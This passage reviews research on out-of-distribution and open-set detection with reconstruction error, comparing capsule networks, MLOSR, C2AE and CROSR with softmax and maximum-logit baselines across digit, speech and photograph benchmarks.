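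For speech, Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that the test noises differ from the synthetic ones used in training. That makes the result more impressive than the one on Gaussian images, but except for Chinese speech, the abnormal inputs in both training and testing are clean speech with added noise. The module's AUROC on Chinese speech, 90%, is its lowest on the speech test sets. The baseline did about as well on Chinese speech as on the average noise, so the Chinese recordings were not unusually hard to begin with.

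Training on outliers can greatly improve OOD detection without a decoder. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, fine-tuned ordinary classifiers to spread their probability evenly over the classes when given images from a large, varied collection. They then tested how well the maximum softmax probability detected other kinds of OOD images. Average AUROC rose from 89% to 98% for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and from 98% to 100% for a classifier of house numbers in street photographs.

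However, the same paper gives a reason to doubt that corrupted examples explain everything. When Hendrycks and colleagues used noised training images as the outliers, the classifier quickly learned to recognise the noise but became no better at detecting other OOD images. If the same holds for digits, noise training alone can't explain the module's near-perfect scores on printed letters and photographs, and the squared differences probably contributed something. But Hendrycks and colleagues limit this finding to complex data, which MNIST is not, and the digit scorer also trained on blurred and turned images. The finding applies even less to speech, where most test inputs were noisy too.

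Better confidence scores from joint training seem unlikely to explain the result, because the baseline, which uses the classifier's own confidence, averaged about 93% on the five digit tests both with and without a decoder.

### The missing ablation

An ablation, in which researchers remove parts of a system to see what each contributes, would settle most of this. Researchers could train three scorers on the same clean and corrupted images, giving one only the squared differences, another only the raw outputs and the hidden layer, and the third everything. Comparing the third with the second would show what reconstruction adds to the information already in the classifier. Testing a plain threshold on the total reconstruction error, set using only clean images, would show how much the results depend on the corrupted examples.

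Hendrycks and Gimpel did not run this experiment, and nobody appears to have run it since, although the digit version would take only minutes on a modern computer.

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) provide the closest substitute in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*. One of the detectors they tested uses only the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained separately from any classifier. They tuned its threshold on one outlier dataset and tested it on others. Its accuracy was nearly perfect on MNIST. Reconstruction error alone might therefore have been enough for the 2016 digit results, with the scorer's other inputs adding little.

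Shafaei and colleagues found that OOD images could have errors that were too high or too low, so they modified the usual rule to flag any error far above or below a typical value, which improved accuracy. The abnormality module could learn a similar two-sided rule from its corrupted examples.

The detector's accuracy also dropped quickly on more complex images. This suggests that results on digits, including those from any ablation, are weak evidence of how well reconstruction error works on photographs. The autoencoders had no classification head, so the experiment did not test whether joint training would have helped.

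Shafaei and colleagues also show that training on outliers can generalise badly. They trained networks to separate a familiar dataset from one outlier dataset. The networks did this almost perfectly, but on outliers from a third dataset their average accuracy fell to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### How easy the digit tests were

The digit experiment is very easy by present standards. The softmax baseline already scored 95% or more on three of the five OOD datasets, which left little room for improvement. Most MNIST pixels are black, so counting black pixels would probably separate digits from random noise and from most photographs. Omniglot is closer to MNIST, but the test kept only 15 of its alphabets because characters in the others overlap with digits. Excluding those alphabets is reasonable, since accepting a character that looks like a 1 is hardly a mistake, but it removes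 the hardest cases.

Shafaei and colleagues found that a simple detector, based on the distance from an input to its nearest training images, matched or beat more elaborate ones on small greyscale images. On larger, more varied images it did little better than chance, and even the best method they tested averaged less than 80% accuracy over all datasets. The softmax baseline declines similarly. Hendrycks and colleagues measured its average AUROC at 98% for house numbers, 73% for CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and 65% for Tiny ImageNet (200 classes).

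None of the five digit tests involved a new class from the same dataset, such as a 7 shown to a network trained on the other nine digits. Hendrycks and Gimpel ran that kind of test on text, leaving five of twenty newsgroup topics out of training. The baseline reached only 75%, which left plenty of room for improvement, but they report no result for the abnormality module. They write that the module beats the baseline on some tasks but not all. Both of their tables show it ahead on every dataset, so the paper gives no figures for the tasks where it did not beat the baseline.

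## Rebuilding the input from the predicted class alone

The decoders described so far could use the whole code, regardless of the predicted class. A capsule network's decoder uses only the part of the code that belongs to the predicted class. If an input belongs to no known class, its reconstruction should therefore resemble a member of the predicted class, which would make the reconstruction error large.

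### A vector for each class

In an ordinary digit classifier, the last layer has ten numbers, one per digit. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, replaced each of those numbers with a vector of 16. They call the group of neurons that outputs such a vector a capsule. The length of the vector stands for the probability that its digit is in the image, and the direction describes how the digit looks. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the network passes each raw vector $s$ through a squashing function:

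$$v = \frac{\lVert s\rVert^2}{1+\lVert s\rVert^2}\,\frac{s}{\lVert s\rVert}$$

A raw vector of length 3 keeps its direction but shrinks to a length of 0.9, and one of length 1/3 shrinks to 0.1. In training, the classification loss penalises the correct digit's vector if it is shorter than 0.9, and every other vector if it is longer than 0.1. Unlike softmax probabilities, the ten lengths don't have to add up to 1, so all of them can be short when an image resembles no digit.

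The digit vectors are weighted sums of predictions from 1,152 smaller capsules, each of which describes part of the image with 8 numbers. A procedure called dynamic routing sets the weights over several rounds, giving more weight to predictions that agree with the current digit vector.

Sabour and colleagues added a decoder to improve classification, not to detect unfamiliar inputs. The decoder takes all 160 numbers as input, but during training they set every number to zero except the 16 that belong to the correct digit. At test time, they can instead keep the longest vector, which belongs to the predicted digit. The positions of the 16 remaining numbers identify the class, and their values describe the details of the image. When Sabour and colleagues changed one number at a time, they found that the numbers controlled features such as stroke thickness, slant and the length of the tail of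 a 2. One of the 16 almost always controlled the digit's width.

The reconstruction term, a sum of squared pixel differences, had a weight of only 0.0005, but it lowered the error rate on test digits from 0.35% to 0.25%.

### What comes back for an unfamiliar input

One of the paper's test images shows a 5 that the network classified as a 3. Decoding from the vector for either digit produced an image of that digit.

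This is because, during training, the decoder's 16 input positions for the digit 3 held non-zero values only when the image was a 3, so the decoder learned to turn them into 3s of varying slant, width and thickness. If the network assigns an unfamiliar character to the class 3, the decoder can adjust those properties, but it has never learned to draw anything other than a 3 from those positions.

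Rebuilding the input from the predicted class alone stops the network from copying an input by mixing features of several classes. Suppose each input has two values, and class A varies only in the first and class B only in the second. A linear decoder with one code number for each class can copy the input $(3, 3)$ exactly, although no training input had two large values. If the decoder can use only the number for the predicted class, it returns $(3, 0)$ or $(0, 3)$, with a squared error of 9 in either case. Like the linear network, it would still copy $(40, 0)$ perfectly, even if no training value was close to 40. In a capsule network, the squashing function keeps every code shorter than 1, which should limit this problem.

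The decoder's behaviour on unfamiliar codes is not guaranteed, because training includes no such codes, though some later methods train the decoder to fail when given a wrong label. *DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018), the first paper to use capsule reconstructions as a detector, shows 6s and 9s with small perturbations that made the network classify them as 1s. The reconstructions looked more like a 1 than like the input. Other perturbed digits in the paper produced reconstructions that resembled no digit. Both outcomes are useful for detection, which only requires the reconstruction to differ from the input.

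Perturbed digits still belong to the known classes, so they don't test detection of new ones. Li, Kiringa and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Deep Anomaly Detection Methods Based on Capsule Net*, tested this by training capsule networks on nine of the ten digits and treating the tenth as OOD. When they left out the 2s, the decoder drew 1s, 3s, 6s and 7s instead, and reconstruction error detected the 2s with an AUROC of 97%. A simpler score, the length of the longest vector, reached 98%. When they left out the 9s, the decoder drew most of them as 4s. Many handwritten 9s differ from a 4 only in whether the top is closed, so their errors were low, and the AUROC was 12 percentage points below that of the simpler score. Reconstruction error therefore detects a new class only when the decoder draws a class that looks different from the input.

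Li and colleagues divide the squared error by the length of the image vector (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values). Without this step, a badly rebuilt 1 could get a lower error than a well-rebuilt 8 because a 1 has less ink.

In Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothes, reconstruction error was better than vector length at detecting unknown kinds of footwear. The networks confidently assigned these to known kinds, such as sneakers to ankle boots. The vector was long, but the reconstruction differed from the input in its details. Vector length was better for tops. On smallNORB, a set of photographs of toys, reconstruction error did no better than chance when animals or cars were the unknown class.

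### Three networks with the same decoder

A capsule network differs from an ordinary classifier in much more than its decoder. Frosst and colleagues compared three networks to find out which part matters for detection. Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) repeated the comparison with more tests in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*.

- The capsule network works as described above and decodes from the winning vector.
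- The class-group network is an ordinary convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across the image. Its last hidden layer is split into one group of units per class. The sum of a group is the raw output for its class, and the decoder receives only the group of the predicted class.
- The whole-layer network is also convolutional, but its decoder receives the entire last hidden layer.

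All three networks have the same number of parameters and the same decoder design, and they misclassify 0.6% or 0.7% of clean digits. Any difference between the two convolutional networks should therefore come from conditioning on the class, and any difference between the capsule and class-group networks should come from the capsules. But Qin and colleagues did not search exhaustively for the best training settings, so small differences may mean little.

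### Corrupted digits

*MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) alters the MNIST test digits in 31 ways that leave them readable to people. Some corruptions add fog, splotches or zigzag lines, others rotate or blur the digit, and one replaces it with the outlines found by an edge detector. Qin and colleagues tested their networks on 17 corruptions.

They set the detection threshold at the usual 95th percentile of validation errors and tuned nothing on corrupted images. An image counts as undetected if the network misclassifies it and its reconstruction error does not exceed the threshold. The table gives the share of all images that each network misclassified, followed by the share that went undetected.

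| Corruption | Capsule network | Class-group network | Whole-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 / 0.2 | 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.6 / 0.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 12.1 / 0.0 | 9.8 / 0.0 | 6.7 / 0.0 |
| Zigzag lines | 16.9 / 0.0 | 18.4 / 0.0 | 17.5 / 0.0 |
| Edges only | 21.5 / 0.0 | 34.6 / 0.0 | 23.4 / 0.0 |
| Fog | 83.7 / 0.0 | 66.0 / 0.5 | 65.6 / 0.1 |
| Black and white swapped | 91.0 / 0.0 | 78.1 / 0.0 | 88.1 / 0.0 |
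| Fewer grey levels | 0.7 / 0.1 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.7 / 0.2 |
| Rotation | 6.5 / 2.2 | 6.1 / 1.6 | 6.5 / 3.4 |
| Gaussian blur | 10.3 / 4.1 | 6.7 / 4.2 | 8.9 / 6.4 |
| Reduced contrast | 92.0 / 0.0 | 72.0 / 32.6 | 73.4 / 49.4 |

*Misclassified / misclassified and not flagged, in percent of all images.*

The undetected rate ignores corrupted images that the network classifies correctly, so it does not show what share of all corrupted images the detector flags. A network that makes few mistakes gets a low rate even if its detector never flags an image. With fewer grey levels, the capsule network misclassified 0.7% of the images and flagged most of those, but the rate does not show how many of the other 99.3% were flagged. The figures for fog are much more informative, because the network misclassified 83.7% of the images and the detector must have flagged at least those.

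The same reasoning gives bounds on the share of faint digits that each network's detector flagged in the contrast row. The share is at least 92% for the capsule network, between 24% (the difference between its two figures) and 50.6% for the whole-layer network, and between 39.4% and 67.4% for the class-group network.

Excluding contrast, the undetected rate over the other 16 corruptions averages 0.5% for the capsule network, 0.6% for the class-group network and 0.9% for the whole-layer network. So on most corruptions, the capsule network is barely better than the class-group network, and the whole-layer network, whose decoder is unconditioned, does nearly as well.

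The decoders learned to draw clean digits on a black background, which fits the pattern across corruptions. Fog, noise and zigzag lines can't be part of such a drawing, so they remain in the difference between the input and its reconstruction. Several of these corruptions would be easy to detect without a decoder. For example, average brightness alone would reveal a digit with black and white swapped. Blur is harder to detect because reconstructions tend to be smooth too. Slight rotation is also harder because the rotated digit resembles a slanted one, which the code can describe. The capsule network's detector missed at least a third of the misclassified images in both cases.

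Qin and colleagues don't explain the contrast row. One likely factor is that a faint image produces little error even when the decoder reconstructs it badly. Take a digit with 100 white pixels on a black background. If the decoder returns a blank image, the squared error is 100. If the strokes have only a fifth of their normal brightness, the same blank image gives a squared error of 4. So a decoder that returns a faint image, as deep networks may do when their outputs drift towards a constant, will get a low error on a faint digit. The capsule network would avoid these low errors if its decoder kept drawing digits at full brightness.

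In the row for clean digits, the capsule network's detector flags about 5% of all images, but about two thirds of those the network misclassifies. This makes sense because a network that mistakes a 5 for a 3 reconstructs a 3, which doesn't match the input. The whole-layer network's detector flags only about a third of the clean digits that its network misclassifies. The shares for misclassified digits are rough, since each is based on about 60 images. Still, they suggest that class-conditional error responds to misclassifications as well as unfamiliar inputs, and an alarm doesn't distinguish between the two.

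Catching mistakes also doesn't make a classifier more accurate. Averaged over all 17 corruptions, the capsule network misclassified 26% of the images, while the other two each misclassified about 22%. Mu and Gilmer found a wider gap on their main set of 15 corruptions, where a capsule network from Frosst and colleagues classified 77.6% of the digits correctly and a simple convolutional network classified 91.2% correctly. Qin and colleagues conclude that their method can work as a general OOD detector. The results on corrupted digits support this for conspicuous changes to very simple images, but the digits include no new classes.

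### Images perturbed on purpose

The main aim of both papers was to detect adversarial examples, which are images with small changes chosen to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Such an image usually looks the same as the original to a person. The papers measured how many of these images both changed the predicted label and escaped detection.

On digits, the detectors caught nearly all perturbations that were not designed to evade them. For three of the four kinds of perturbation, the undetected rate was 0% in all three networks. The fourth kind, which aimed at a particular wrong label, succeeded against the capsule network 99% of the time, but only 2% of the images went undetected, compared with 8% for the class-group network and 47% for the whole-layer network. Results were worse on more complex images. On house numbers from street photographs, between 45% and 90% of the images perturbed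 with the three stronger kinds went undetected in the capsule network.

Many more perturbed inputs went undetected when Qin and colleagues chose the perturbations to evade the detector. The table shows the undetected rates for perturbations meant to produce a particular wrong label.

| Images | Capsule network | Class-group network | Whole-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 33.7 | 68.1 | 71.2 |
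| Street numbers | 79.2 | 97.9 | 99.3 |

*Undetected rate in percent.*

When the attack was also designed to evade the detector, the share of altered digit images that changed the capsule network's label fell from 86% to 51%. Qin and colleagues argue that some of the undetected images should not count as failures. In a random sample of street numbers altered so that the capsule network would label them 0, many looked like a 0. If a person would also call the image a 0, the label is arguably right and there is nothing to detect. Qin and colleagues rarely saw this resemblance with the convolutional networks.

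That argument is partly convincing, but it also confirms a limit of the method. A low error shows only that the input is close to something the decoder can produce for the predicted class. The input may still come from a different source than the training data, as these images did.

In a follow-up, *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020) report that a single threshold on the reconstruction error was not enough for effective detection. They added a check on whether another class's vector would rebuild the input better than the predicted class's vector does. For clean images, the predicted class's vector usually does best, probably because training lowers the error of only one vector's reconstruction.

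### Conditioning or capsules?

Qin and colleagues credit both the class-conditional decoder and the capsules, but their results on conditioning are mixed. Conditioning reduced the undetected rate from 49.4% to 32.6% on low-contrast digits, and from 47% to 8% on the hardest of the perturbations designed without regard to the detector. It made little difference when the perturbations were designed to account for the detector and produce a particular label, as the table shows. When they could produce any wrong label, the class-group network did worse than the whole-layer network, leaving 87.7% of digits undetected compared with 70.5%.

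A cleaner comparison on CIFAR-10 kept the capsules in every version. At the same false-alarm rate, a decoder that received only the winning capsule's vector detected more perturbed images than one that received all the vectors. This supports conditioning within capsule networks, but only for perturbations designed to evade the detector.

The evidence for capsules seems stronger, but part of it is disputed. The capsule network beat the class-group network on nearly all of these tests, and Sabour and colleagues had also reported that capsules were more accurate on distorted digits, at 79% against 66% for a convolutional network. Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, argue that this earlier comparison used a weak baseline. They trained a plain convolutional network that averages each feature over the whole image. With the same accuracy on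 undistorted digits, it reached 94% on the distorted ones. A convolutional network with larger filters also did better on overlapping digits, at 97.1% against 95.2%.

Gu and colleagues then removed or replaced the parts of the capsule network one at a time. Dynamic routing, the most distinctive part, lowered accuracy on distorted digits from 93.6% to 90.1%. Gu's later thesis, *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023), cites work in which every routing method proposed by then did worse than uniform or random weights.

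Gu and colleagues found that class-conditional reconstruction makes the individual numbers in the code more meaningful, so that changing one of them visibly changes the reconstruction. It had a similar effect in a convolutional network with class groups, and squashing the groups strengthened the effect. Conditioning on the class was not needed for classification, however. Networks whose decoder used the whole code classified distorted digits slightly more accurately and overlapping digits about as accurately.

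These findings don't directly contradict the detection results, because Gu and colleagues did not use reconstruction error for detection. They also left out perturbed images, because they saw no way to reach a solid conclusion while attacks and defences kept improving. But their experiments suggest a different explanation for the capsule network's lead. The class-group network of Qin and colleagues lacks both routing and squashing, so either could be responsible. Squashing seems more likely, because it limits which codes the decoder can receive, while routing did harm in most of Gu and colleagues' tests. They also built a convolutional network with class groups and squashing, which is equivalent to a capsule network without routing. Running it on the corrupted digits with a detection threshold would show whether the 0.0% in the contrast row depends on routing.

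### Pixel distance and backgrounds

Both detection papers name the distance measure as a weakness. The method uses pixel distance to measure visual similarity, which can fail even for very simple images. Suppose an image contains one vertical stroke, 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide. A reconstruction with the stroke one pixel too far to the right has a squared error of 40, because 20 pixels are wrongly dark and 20 are wrongly bright. A reconstruction with no stroke has a squared error of 20, so it scores better even though it looks less like the original.

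Pixel distance roughly tracks likeness for digits, which are centred and similar in size, but two large photographs of the same thing can be very far apart in pixels. Frosst and colleagues say the measure fails on CIFAR-10, while Qin and colleagues, whose paper shares three authors with theirs, say it roughly holds there. Both groups expect trouble on ImageNet.

Backgrounds cause a separate problem. The decoder has to rebuild the entire image from one class's vector, which works for a digit on a black background. In a photograph of a dog on a beach, the vector for "dog" would also have to describe the sand and the sea. Qin and colleagues call this approach misguided for ImageNet. Sabour and colleagues had already noticed that capsules tend to account for everything in an image, and blamed varied backgrounds for their mediocre 10.6% error rate on CIFAR-10. A background that the vector can't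 encode raises the detection threshold, just as too short a code does in a linear network.

The 2020 follow-up adds background capsules. The decoder receives them along with the winning class vector, which therefore no longer has to describe the background. But this probably weakens the restriction that made the method attractive, because nothing in the architecture stops the background capsules from encoding parts of an unfamiliar object. In the version for street numbers, the network has 25 capsules, and each class vector has only 4 numbers. If ten of the capsules are for the digits, the background accounts for 60 of the 64 numbers the decoder receives.

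Later detectors still condition on the predicted class, but they drop the pixel distance and replace the jointly trained decoder with a separate image generator. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Semantic Mismatch under Masking*, Yang, Gao and Xu (2022) hide a random part of the image and have the generator fill it in to match the predicted class. The visible part helps the generator restore a familiar image that was classified correctly, whereas the result for an unfamiliar image tends to differ dramatically from the original, especially in the hidden part. They then compare the meaning of the original and generated images. In *DIFFGUARD*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) say this method worked very well on small datasets but did not extend to ImageNet, because generators of that type are too hard to train at that scale. They use pretrained diffusion models instead and report good results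 on hard cases from ImageNet.

The classifier's mistakes also affect these methods. *Dual Conditioned Diffusion Models for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) uses fetal ultrasound videos and takes its labels from a separate classifier that is 88% accurate. The method relies on unfamiliar images getting a wrong label. But if that accuracy holds in use, about 12% of familiar images also get a wrong label, and the generator is then guided to rebuild them as the wrong class.

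## Rejecting unknown classes by reconstruction error

A capsule network's decoder gets only the predicted class's part of the code. Oza and Patel (2019), in *Deep CNN-based Multi-task Learning for Open-Set Recognition*, tried a simpler design that gives the decoder the whole code. They trained their network, MLOSR, jointly to classify and reconstruct, and used its reconstruction error for open-set recognition, where papers call the training classes "known" and all others "unknown".

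### Training and testing the network

MLOSR's loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\,0.5\,C(x_i,y_i) + 0.5\,\lVert x_i-\hat{x}_i\rVert_1\Big]$$

where $C$ is the usual logarithmic classification loss and the second term adds up the absolute differences between the input and its reconstruction. Equal weights do not mean equal influence. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so an average difference of only 0.05 adds up to about 154, while guessing at random among six classes costs 1.8. If the code follows the formula, reconstruction dominates the training.

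Each batch of 64 images gives one gradient step, which updates the encoder, the head and the decoder. The head's gradient comes only from the classification loss and the decoder's only from the reconstruction loss, while the encoder's comes from both. Oza and Patel stop training when the reconstruction loss is "sufficiently small", but they don't give a number.

At test time, the network computes a label and a reconstruction error for each image. It returns the label if the error is below the detection threshold and "unknown" otherwise. The predicted label has no effect on the error.

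### Fitting the tail of the errors

Oza and Patel do not set the threshold at a percentile of validation errors. They fit a curve to the largest errors on known classes, using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare, large values. By the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, the amounts by which values exceed a high cut-off approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, for a wide range of underlying distributions. The probability that an excess is at most $v$ is then

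$$G(v) = 1-\Big(1+\frac{\zeta v}{\mu}\Big)^{-1/\zeta}$$

Here $\mu$ sets the scale and $\zeta$ the shape. A positive $\zeta$ means very large errors are fairly common, and as $\zeta$ approaches 0 the formula becomes $1-e^{-v/\mu}$.

The paper mistakenly omits the minus signs from the exponents here, which would make every probability negative. It also mislabels the theorem "Generalized Extreme Value", the name of a different distribution that describes the maximum of many samples rather than the excess over a cut-off. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) defines that distribution, which combines the Fréchet, Weibull and Gumbel families.

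MLOSR fits the curve to the 20 largest training errors and flags an image when $G$ reaches 0.5. (One passage in the paper reverses this rule, but the pseudocode is correct.) Suppose there are 1,000 training images, the 21st-largest error is 100, and the 20 larger errors exceed it by 10 on average. If $\zeta$ is 0, the best fit is $\mu = 10$. $G$ then reaches 0.5 at an excess of $10\ln 2$, or about 6.9, so the threshold is about 106.9. About ten training images, or 1%, have errors above this threshold.

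Because the tail always contains 20 errors, about ten training images exceed the threshold however large the training set is. Six classes of CIFAR-10 have 30,000 training images, so MLOSR would flag about 0.03% of them, compared with 5% for a threshold at the 95th percentile. The rate on new images from the familiar classes should be somewhat higher, since networks tend to reconstruct their training images better. With such a high threshold, MLOSR probably accepts many images from unknown classes.

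The theory also has little effect on the threshold at this setting. If $\zeta$ were 0.5 and the average excess still 10, the threshold would be 104.1 instead of 106.9. Using the tenth-largest error as the threshold would give a similar result. The shape would matter much more if MLOSR flagged images only when $G$ reached 0.99, because the threshold would then be 146 for $\zeta = 0$ and 190 for $\zeta = 0.5$. Since $G$ never falls as the error grows, fitting the curve can't improve the AUROC, which depends only on how the errors rank the images.

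### Scores and an ablation

Oza and Patel used a standard set of tests. For MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house numbers from street photographs), they picked six of the ten classes at random as known and treated the other four as unknown. The CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 tests have four known classes from CIFAR-10 and 10 or 50 unknown ones from CIFAR-100. The TinyImageNet test has 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones. Averaged over five random splits, MLOSR's AUROC was 99% on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 72% on TinyImageNet. The published figures for the maximum softmax probability were 98%, 68% and 58%.

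They also trained on all of CIFAR-10 and used images from other datasets as unknowns. They report F-scores, which combine precision with the share of each class that the system finds, counting "unknown" as one more class. MLOSR scored between 78% and 84% with a plain convolutional encoder, and between 87% and 93% with DenseNet, a stronger classifier.

Oza and Patel compared four systems on COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects in varying poses, to separate the effect of joint training from that of the error score. They used 15 objects as known and between 15 and 85 as unknown. Thresholding the softmax probability did worst. Thresholding the error of a separately trained autoencoder did better, sharing one encoder between the two tasks improved on that, and also fitting the tail of the error distribution did best. The paper shows these results only as a graph of F-scores.

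Sharing an encoder may have raised the F-score without making the errors better at separating known from unknown objects. Both systems without the fitted tail flagged any image whose error exceeded half of the largest training error, so the threshold depended on a single training image. Joint training may simply have produced a better threshold. It may also have improved the classification of known objects, which counts towards the F-score. An AUROC for each system would have ruled out both explanations.

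### A decoder trained to fail

MLOSR's loss has no term that makes the decoder reconstruct unknown classes badly. A second system, *C2AE* (Oza and Patel, 2019), trains its decoder to produce bad reconstructions as well as good ones.

They first train the encoder and the head on classification alone and then freeze both. The decoder learns from the frozen codes, along with a label vector that has a 1 for one class and a −1 for every other class. Two small networks turn the label vector into a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$ for each number in the code $z$, so the decoder receives

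$$z' = \gamma \odot z + \beta$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Given the code of a 7 and the label "7", the decoder should return the original image. Given the same code and a wrong label, such as "3", it should return a randomly chosen training image that is not a 7. The loss gives a weight of 0.9 to the reconstructions with the right label and 0.1 to those with a wrong one. Since the decoder can't know which random image to return, the best it can do for a wrong label is a compromise between the possible targets.

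At test time, C2AE's decoder reconstructs the image once under each known label, and C2AE keeps the smallest error. That error should be low for an image from a known class, because one of the labels is correct, and high for an image from an unknown class. ImageNet would require 1,000 reconstructions per image, and Oza and Patel acknowledge the added computation.

Trying every label also makes the error less sensitive to misclassification than it was in capsule networks. If the head labels an image of a 5 as a 3, the decoder can still rebuild the image well under the label "5". C2AE then accepts it and returns the label 3.

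The wrong-label errors stand in for the errors of unknown classes when C2AE sets its threshold. Oza and Patel fit generalised Pareto distributions to the upper tail of the right-label errors and the lower tail of the wrong-label ones. They then choose the threshold $\tau$ that minimises

$$(1-p_u)\,P(r_{\text{right}}>\tau) + p_u\,P(r_{\text{wrong}}<\tau)$$

where $r$ is the reconstruction error and $p_u$ the share of inputs expected to be unknown. Unlike a percentile, this threshold depends on how common unknown inputs are, and it rises when they are rare. The user has to guess $p_u$, however.

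On SVHN, the wrong-label errors were distributed much like those of real unknown digits. This may not hold elsewhere, because a familiar image with a wrong label differs from an unfamiliar image. The decoder could learn its task largely by checking whether the code fits the label. An unknown character whose code resembles that of a 3 would pass this check under the label "3", and the system would then reject it only if the decoder reconstructed it badly, as in MLOSR.

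C2AE's AUROC was 90% on CIFAR-10 and 75% on TinyImageNet, both higher than MLOSR's, and the two systems scored about the same on digits. C2AE's encoder never trained on reconstruction, so joint training is not necessary for a useful reconstruction error. The comparison does not show that joint training does harm, because the two systems also differ in how their decoders use labels.

An experiment on photographs of faces, with 12 people as known classes, supports training the decoder on wrong labels. As the number of unknown people grew, performance fell quickly with a decoder trained only to rebuild images well, but stayed fairly stable with one also trained on wrong labels. But the two systems also set their thresholds differently, which could explain part of the gap.

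### Using the code instead of the error

Yoshihashi, You and colleagues (2018), in *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition*, use a decoder only during training. Small side branches in their system, CROSR, compress the classifier's features at several depths into codes of 32 numbers each, which help the decoder rebuild the image. The branches matter because a classifier's last layers discard too much information. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), this loss makes known and unknown images hard to tell apart.

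At test time, CROSR joins the codes and the class outputs into one vector and measures its distance from the average vector of each known class. It decides whether a distance is too large using a Weibull distribution fitted to the largest distances in each class, and does not use the reconstruction error.

In the linear network with $k = 2$, this kind of score would catch $(40, 0, 0)$, which reconstruction error misses, but would miss $(0, 0, 3)$, whose code is ordinary. The two scores therefore complement each other, at least in the linear case. Distance from the average code also helps limit what Mahdavi and Carvalho call open space risk, the risk of accepting inputs far from any training example.

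CROSR's experiments separate the effect of joint training from that of the choice of score better than MLOSR's do. The table gives F-scores for networks trained on MNIST and tested with Omniglot characters as unknowns, and for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with cropped ImageNet photographs as unknowns.

| Training | Evidence used at test time | MNIST | CIFAR-10, plain network | CIFAR-10, DenseNet |
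|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | Class outputs | 68.0 | 66.0 | 69.6 |
| Joint | Class outputs | 78.0 | 65.5 | 72.9 |
| Joint | Class outputs and codes | 79.3 | 72.1 | 73.3 |

*F-score in percent.*

On digits, joint training accounts for almost the whole gain, even though the detector uses only the class outputs. With the plain network on CIFAR-10, joint training alone does not help, and the codes add almost seven points. With DenseNet, the gain again comes mainly from joint training, which on its own raised the score by between 0.2 and 7.2 points across the four sets of unknown photographs. These results do not fit well with Yoshihashi and colleagues' conclusion that adding only a reconstruction term brings no gain on natural images.

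The codes also have to be short. When Yoshihashi and colleagues added values from side branches without compression to the evidence, the score on the cropped photographs fell from 65.3% to 62.1%. They argue that outliers are harder to detect in vectors with many dimensions.

In *Reconstruction guided Meta-learning for Few Shot Open Set Recognition*, Nag, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2021) trained a decoder to draw a standard image of the class, such as a clean traffic sign for a photograph of a dirty one, rather than copy the input. They had only a few examples of each class, and a decoder that copies its input overfits with so little data. A small network then uses the reconstruction error, the code and the class scores to predict whether the input belongs to a known class, much like Hendrycks and Gimpel's abnormality module.

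### A better-trained classifier

MLOSR and C2AE beat the softmax baseline by wide margins on photographs, but that baseline was badly trained. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, traced the baseline's usual figures to a 2018 paper by Lawrence Neal and colleagues, whose public code trained each network for only 30 passes through the data. The baseline's AUROC on TinyImageNet was 57.7% with this training and 68.9% with 100 passes.

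Vaze and colleagues then improved the classifier with ordinary techniques: longer training, a better learning-rate schedule, stronger random distortions of the training images, and label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability to the wrong classes. They also replaced the maximum softmax probability with the maximum logit, the largest raw output before softmax. The AUROC on TinyImageNet rose to 83.0%, and accuracy on the known classes rose from 64% to 84%.

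| System | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, 30 passes | 97.8 | 88.6 | 67.7 | 81.6 | 80.5 | 57.7 |
| CROSR | 99.1 | 89.9 | – | – | – | 58.9 |
| MLOSR | 98.9 | 92.1 | 84.5 | 89.5 | 87.7 | 71.8 |
| C2AE | 98.9 | 92.2 | 89.5 | 95.5 | 93.7 | 74.8 |
| Softmax, better training | 98.6 | 96.0 | 90.1 | 95.6 | 94.0 | 82.7 |
| Maximum logit, better training | 99.3 | 97.1 | 93.6 | 97.9 | 96.5 | 83.0 |

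*AUROC in percent. CROSR's figures are those that Vaze and colleagues list. The MLOSR paper credits it with 99.8, 95.5 and 67.0.*

The well-trained softmax baseline matches or beats C2AE on every dataset except MNIST, without a decoder. On CIFAR-10, C2AE led the old baseline by 22 points but trails the well-trained one by less than one point. Some of that 22-point lead may have come from longer training. Oza and Patel copied the baseline's figures from the 2018 paper but trained their own networks on a different schedule, and they do not report accuracy on the known classes for these splits.

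This removes most of the evidence that reconstruction error helps on these tests, but it does not show that the error is useless. Vaze and colleagues did not retrain MLOSR or C2AE, but they did retrain two systems that do not use reconstruction error. One of them, which trains on generated images of unknown classes, improved from 70% to 87% on CIFAR-10. The other, the strongest system of the time, ended up within 0.03 points of the maximum logit on average. C2AE would be easy to test the same way, because its decoder can be attached to any trained classifier. A useful test would compare the maximum logit alone with the maximum logit combined with reconstruction error.

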